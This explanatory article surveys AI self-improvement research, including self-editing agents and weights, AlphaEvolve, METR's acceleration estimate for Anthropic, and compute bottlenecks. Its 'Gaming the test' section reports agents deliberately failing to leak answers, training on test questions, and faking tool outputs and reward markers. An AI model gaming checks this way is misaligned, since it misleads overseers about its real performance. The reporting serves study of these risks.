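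The system also relies on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. But an agent that is good at writing a feature may be bad at deciding which feature to write, and the benchmark mainly tests the writing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how productive a whole branch of the agents' family tree is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore count for more than a strong agent with poor ones.

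The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't edit its own search procedure. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure that produces their modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits them with gains in more than one domain. That brings them closer to open-ended self-improvement, but it also creates more opportunities for a modification to damage the process that is supposed to catch mistakes.

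### Changing the weights

A model can also change its own weights by writing its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which the model writes a "self-edit" of training data and, optionally, settings such as the learning rate. A fixed training procedure applies the edit. An outer loop tries many self-edits and uses the results to train the model to write better ones.

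In one test, the model read a passage, trained on data it had written about the passage, and then answered questions without seeing the text again. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own data worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SEAL therefore improves the model's ability to improve, since the model gets better at writing lessons for itself. But each lesson mostly teaches it the content of a passage, which doesn't obviously help it write the next lesson. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that improves the scaffold, but that SEAL and the paper's own experiments allow only training data and settings.

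Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and access to its weights through a Python session. In each session the model could run itself up to 20 times, to compare edited with unedited weights on the same problems or to inspect its hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. The session blocked the usual training tools, so every new weight value came from code the model wrote.

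In the main experiment, the researchers' software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. The best of the three submitted edits raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

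The best edit just raised one parameter by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. After that, fewer answers hit the limit on tokens, the units of text that a model produces. The unedited model often got stuck repeating itself, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 80.5% of the unedited model's answers hit the limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. So the edit probably helped the model finish answers it could already find and taught it little new mathematics.

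An experiment at MIT a few weeks earlier suggests the same conclusion. The Rio Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights, mainly because the edits stopped the model from repeating itself. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

The gains in Fan and colleagues' experiment did not compound over the eight sessions, because every session started from the original weights. They write that their model "keeps getting better", but accuracy appears to climb because each submitted edit replaced the one before it, and the three edits happened to come in order of increasing gain. If the sessions were independent, that order would occur by chance one time in six. The original model also did all the editing, so the experiment can't show whether a self-edited model is a better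 editor.

They also report that the ability emerges with scale. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, while the 4- and 9-billion versions broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 27-billion version's successful self-edits came from sessions with a lower token limit, which left time for more tests. In its one session with the same limit as the smaller models, it withdrew its edit.

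A second task gives better evidence that model size matters. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise and asked the intact model to repair the damaged copy. The largest version found the faulty matrix and raised the copy's accuracy on maths problems from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. None of the smaller versions repaired any of the damage. The largest version had worked only with text problems, but its repair also restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. The Rio Times had found no independent replication of any of these results by 26 November 2026.

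### How a 23% gain became 1%

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, can work on the training process itself. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how the user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Two Gemini models propose edits, the function scores each new program, and a database supplies good earlier programs for the models to draw on in later proposals. The Gemini models' weights stay fixed during the search.

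One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The system searched for better rules for dividing the matrices into blocks, and the evaluator measured the running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the rest for a final test. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the version that human experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

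The gain shrinks because the kernel is a small part of training. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's own running time by about 19%. If that saves only 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that 5%. A second 23% speed-up would save only about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share.

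Cunningham and colleagues estimate that gaining one ECI point would take about fifteen savings of this size. A 1% saving makes the next Gemini model slightly cheaper to train, but AlphaEvolve gets better at finding improvements only if Google uses the money saved to make that model more capable.

The time engineers saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve reduced several months of work on the kernel to days, although Google DeepMind's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original effort as weeks. Other results were also small relative to the systems involved. AlphaEvolve used a simulator of Google's data centres to find a new scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but other design tools independently found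 the same simplification.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaEvolve improves its own search. Its language models can rewrite the instructions they receive, and the search did worse on a matrix multiplication problem when Novikov and colleagues turned this off. It also did worse when every proposal started from the original program, and when only a small language model wrote the proposals. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of language model samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Better models seem to make the search more productive, but people designed both systems, so not all of that difference came from the models.

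A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It had also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, work that used to take people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already removed most of the inefficiencies that were easy to fix in their own training. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so there is no public evidence on whether a second year of searching saved more than the first.

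### Gaming the test

Each of these loops raises a score, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is to exploit a flaw in the test. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several cases. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems have a day to build a working agent. One wrote a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the answers. Even with such tricks available, only five of 39 configurations beat a baseline built by a human engineer. In PostTrainBench, agents have to improve a language model through further training. Some trained it on the test questions, and others downloaded an already tuned model instead.

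According to the same overview, the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs contain faked tool outputs and altered reward markers. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, but warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, a self-improvement loop could make the problem worse with each generation.

Stronger models reportedly game tests more often and in ways that are harder to spot. If so, a fixed test becomes less reliable as the loop succeeds, because a model that gets better at finding improvements also gets better at finding flaws in the test. In Burtsev's terms, χ would fall over time.

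A score can mislead even when the system hasn't cheated. A 2026 system called SIA changes both the scaffold and the weights. On a legal classification task, scaffold changes alone reached at most 50% accuracy, and changing the weights as well raised that to 70%. But SIA was tested on the same tasks it had optimized for, so the result doesn't show how it would do on new ones. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, lists self-modifications that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the problems it has seen in its own work.

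In mathematics, the evaluator can be much stricter. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a tighter limit on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program, which then ran for about five hours and produced a candidate limit. A separate program recomputed the result in exact arithmetic to make sure the improvement wasn't due to rounding errors. This check recovers some of the certainty that Schmidhuber wanted, but it certifies only the answer and doesn't show whether the system that found it has improved.

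Even there, people have to turn the problem into something a computer can score. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

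## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

A system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine improves one program, as measured by one score. An AI company runs a much larger loop, in which many people and AI agents work on data, training methods and experiments, and the finished model helps build the next one. Outsiders can see very little of this, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its process, and METR published its findings on 5 November.

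People use findings like these to support three claims. The first is that AI helps with AI research, which hardly anyone now disputes. The second is that AI progress has become faster as a result. The third and most ambitious is that the acceleration will sustain itself, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner even if the number of staff and chips stops growing. METR mainly investigated whether progress has become faster.

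### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's list of what it could examine, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

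METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff share this view, though they still disagree among themselves. METR had reason to expect a smaller effect, as it explains in the German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Returns diminish and progress depends on growth in compute, so a clear acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

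The "twice" is a judgement based partly on a measurement. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical method called item response theory estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. The way to look for acceleration is to fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

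METR set the date at October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 across other reasonable choices.

The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a poor starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparing them misleading. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

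The result depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to including models Anthropic had not yet released, which no one outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

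Without those models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. A single jump can easily look like a faster rate. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one new model adds an extra 10, that year's progress is 1.67 times the usual amount, but the next year's gain may be 15 points again. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways to check this. The unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in rate, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. So the rate probably did increase, but the increase may have been smaller than a factor of 1.9.

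### Progress on tasks that a computer can grade

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade automatically. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

This is a serious limitation because companies can most easily train models on problems whose answers they can check. An AI agent that tries out changes to a training method also needs a score to judge which ones worked. Progress should therefore speed up first on the kinds of tasks that make up a benchmark index, so the index would exaggerate how much faster models are improving overall.

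The choice of benchmarks affects a capability index even when all the tasks are gradable. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on math benchmarks, than their overall scores would predict. A company that gave software more weight in its index would get a different curve for the same models.

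METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in a model's real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing, but its growth had not sped up in a way that could explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this number substantially uncertain.

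The 80% applies to the increase in speed. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would still move about 1.2 times as fast as before. So even on METR's central figures, AI alone has multiplied Anthropic's speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is slightly less than double.

METR also says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the trend bends. In a reply to METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes one such cause, large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, since they were still too weak. Anthropic's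 scores did not speed up similarly until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later.

The OpenAI case shows that a company can double its pace without much help from AI, so the doubling at Anthropic is by itself only weak evidence of AI's contribution. However, the two doublings may have different causes, and nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy.

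The jump at Mythos Preview has a similar problem. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying, based on interviews with the people involved, that the advances behind the model came "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

None of this contradicts METR's 80% figure, which describes October 2026. But if other causes started the acceleration and AI now drives most of it, then during the year AI must have either replaced those causes as they faded or added to them. A single straight line through the scores since October 2025 can't show that. METR's view depends on what it learned about how Anthropic's researchers work, and most of the best evidence is missing from the public version.

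According to METR, Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports METR's judgement that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

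### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which ran to about 100 pages in full. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

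Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that cutting this information makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

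His reason is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, which METR considers far from ideal. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public chart. That may be true, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's conclusion probably deserves more trust than the chart alone would justify, but the hidden evidence may not prove it.

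In the public version of an earlier risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

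A factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if overall capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks Anthropic already meets it, based on METR's public findings (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

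METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic has published more of its own measurements than METR could. The following come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

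| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 | Eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52 times (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
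| Suggests a better next step than the researcher did | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 64% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

These figures are strong evidence that AI now does much of the work, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up research. Claude could write 80% of the lines merged into a company's shared codebase while people still spent most of their time deciding what to build. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain because it measures quantity and ignores quality.

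The small training program is a better test of research skill. Claude gets working code and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic sets the goal and supplies the evaluator, so the test doesn't measure whether Claude can decide what is worth speeding up.

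The last row concerns that sort of decision. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point, and another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have chosen better, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than a researcher. The rise from 51% is more informative, though it still depends on Claude as the judge.

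In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

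In September 2026 Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. This share doesn't measure how fast research is moving. If people hand over the easiest quarter of the work and the rest still sets the pace, progress may hardly speed up. Also in September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the rate of progress. According to thezvi, it estimated the rate at no less than 1.5 times what it was before.

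In the same month, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. This claim is again about the tasks AI can do, and the post gives no rate of progress to compare with METR's.

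### Why self-reported productivity misleads

Researchers at Anthropic say AI makes them much more productive. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of its research teams was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months before.

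METR has a particular reason to distrust self-reported speedups. In the first half of 2025, it gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from projects they knew well and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial can't be used to judge how useful AI is now, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

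People can also answer different questions without realising it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR expects speed to overstate value, and it has tentative reasons to think even the value figures are too high. Looking back to March 2025, the same respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, though the developers in the trial were working more slowly with AI around that time. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast gives some reason to doubt people's memories of how useful AI was.

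Some of the gap between speed and value comes from work that no one would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour greatly overstates their benefit.

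Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for "four times as productive". AI makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy with its present situation or with one where nobody has AI but every technical employee gets through four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. Anthropic also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

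Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individual engineers would overstate its effect on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of research labour, and finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest.

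The same reasoning can reconcile the 12-fold and 2-fold figures. If AI makes half of the work of building a model 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. This doesn't make the 12-fold figure credible, though. METR calls those answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

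Thomas Kwa of METR started from the eightfold increase in code to try to avoid relying on opinions. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025 and found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If Claude used twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase would be worth only a fourfold one. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

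METR is also sceptical of surveys when the answers are modest. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied heavily on internal survey answers from 16 staff when it argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In the original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little support for that conclusion. It objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

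### Can AI agents do the research alone?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

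Two cases is a small sample, and researchers may be especially hard to satisfy on questions they have worked on themselves. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since. But the result fits what its staff told METR. An agent that can do all the engineering could save a researcher weeks, even if the researcher still has to decide which results to believe. The result may also explain why Anthropic's agents did so well on the supervision problem, where people had already written down how to score an answer, since the two papers came with no such score.

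The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical of the companies' claims. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little improvement in its newer models, despite large gains on other benchmarks. If he is right, that is evidence against the idea that AI will soon do research without people. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research now, because a model that scores no better on whole research tasks could still make its users faster. Naam wrote before METR published its results for Anthropic's unreleased models.

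### Is the acceleration sustaining itself?

METR's figures don't test this, because Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout. Ruling out faster growth in compute shows that extra chips didn't cause the change in speed, but not how fast Anthropic would have moved with only the chips and staff it had in October 2025.

Companies with the same average speedup could also have very different futures. For example, two companies could both average 1.9 times their old pace over a year. One adopts coding agents at the start, jumps to 1.9 and stays there. The other averages 1.4 in the first half of the year and 2.4 in the second, because each model makes the next one easier to build. With only a few models and noisy scores, a straight line could fit both histories. The next year, the first company might slow down as ideas get harder to find, while the second might pass three times its old pace within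 months.

Telling the two companies apart requires knowing whether the pace is still rising and how much of the rise comes from better models rather than from more staff, more chips or wider use of the same models. METR says some growth rates have increased recently, which points towards the second company, but the public can't see which rates increased or by how much. The published figures also don't give the gain in research productivity from each additional index point, which Cunningham and colleagues would compare with their threshold of about 15%.

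METR treats further acceleration as a significant risk. It found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding of them changed several times during the project and it isn't confident in the result. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The project covered only eleven weeks inside one company and could not establish whether it does.

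## What could slow self-improvement down?

A loop in which AI improves AI could run short of ideas, computing power, data or human attention, though METR tentatively found no major bottleneck to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. A shortage might only delay progress, or it might stop progress from accelerating. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency would take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. If a shortage makes each doubling take twice as long, they take 24, 20.8 and 18.2 months, so progress is slower but still speeds up. If the shortage gets worse with each doubling, they might take 12, 14 and 17 months instead, and AI would keep improving but more and more slowly.

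### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of several industries with the research effort behind it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

But ideas can get much harder to find without stopping a loop. Chip density doubled about every two years while research effort grew by only about 7% a year, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. A loop needs only one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, if each doubling of efficiency also doubles its research labour. The return to research was much lower for the American economy as a whole. Chipmakers had to hire their extra researchers, whereas an AI company might get extra research labour from the improvement itself.

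Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe another kind of diminishing returns, which depends on who is searching. They treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but search slowly. An AI agent searches faster for the same money, but it can't reach above a certain height. If q is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the fraction still on the tree is

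q e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose the agent can reach only 40% of the apples, however much the company spends on it. For every $1,000, the agent finds half of the apples it can still reach, and for every $10,000, people find half of all the apples left. The agent picks 20% of the tree's apples with the first $1,000, 10% with the second and 5% with the third. After that it's better to pay people, who would pick about 4% with the next $1,000, compared with 2.5% for the agent.

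Self-improvement could slow down if AI systems run out of easy improvements, and there is some evidence that this happens. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human idea, an optimizer called Muon, saved 21%, while two of the contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. METR tested agents on the same problem in July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. People kept making progress at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. However, METR's curve of the agent's progress comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

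If the apple-picking model is right, each new AI model produces a jump in progress, and then the pace falls back to what people can manage. The standard growth models instead imply a lasting increase in speed. These two patterns could be hard to tell apart in practice, because companies release AI models often and each human discovery gives the agents something new to optimize.

Self-improvement could slow down where improvements to AI are sparse. Cunningham and Shetty compare these improvements to apples on a tree, and an agent's ability to how high it can reach. They show that the loop sustains itself if each extra foot of reach brings in enough apples to add more than a foot to the next agent's reach. In a sparse part of the tree, the loop would fade until human discoveries carried the agents past it. No one has measured how densely these improvements are spaced, and Cunningham and Shetty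 call this part of their model a proof of concept.

### Chips for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. The extra researchers might get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments, or they might just have to wait for chips to become available.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company raises its computing power per worker by σ%. If σ is zero, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe. The table shows what happens when research labour grows while computing power stays fixed, if both inputs have equal weight in the standard formula.

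| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is below 1, the supply of chips eventually caps research effort, however many automated researchers the company has. If it is above 1, the loop accelerates under the same condition as in the Jones equation, λ > β.

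Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But the companies' largest models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-full-size experiments the companies could run, instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

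The same history can support both results. Suppose computing power became ten times cheaper, but a full-size experiment came to need a hundred times as much of it. The companies bought more computing power as its price fell, which looks like substitution. But each experiment became ten times as expensive, and the companies kept running them instead of relying more on researchers' judgement, which suggests they had no good substitute.

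The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-size experiments is therefore an assumption, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for OpenAI in 2024 that puts about 90% of its research and development compute in experiments and 10% in final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

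The first estimate isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu report that their conclusions held in every check they tried, but calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below the dividing line of 1, though the true value could be on either side given the statistical uncertainty.

If σ is below 1, the loop can still speed up for a while, until it nears the cap. Explosive growth would then require β to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a fixed team of people would also get faster and faster without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

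A company could try to get around this limit by learning from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carried over reliably, it could run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

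### Improvements that need large training runs

Some improvements look unimpressive in a small run. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate savings.

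Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the missing gain depends on scale. The biggest example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend holds up to the larger training runs of 2023, the saving there is 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text multiplies the saving by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

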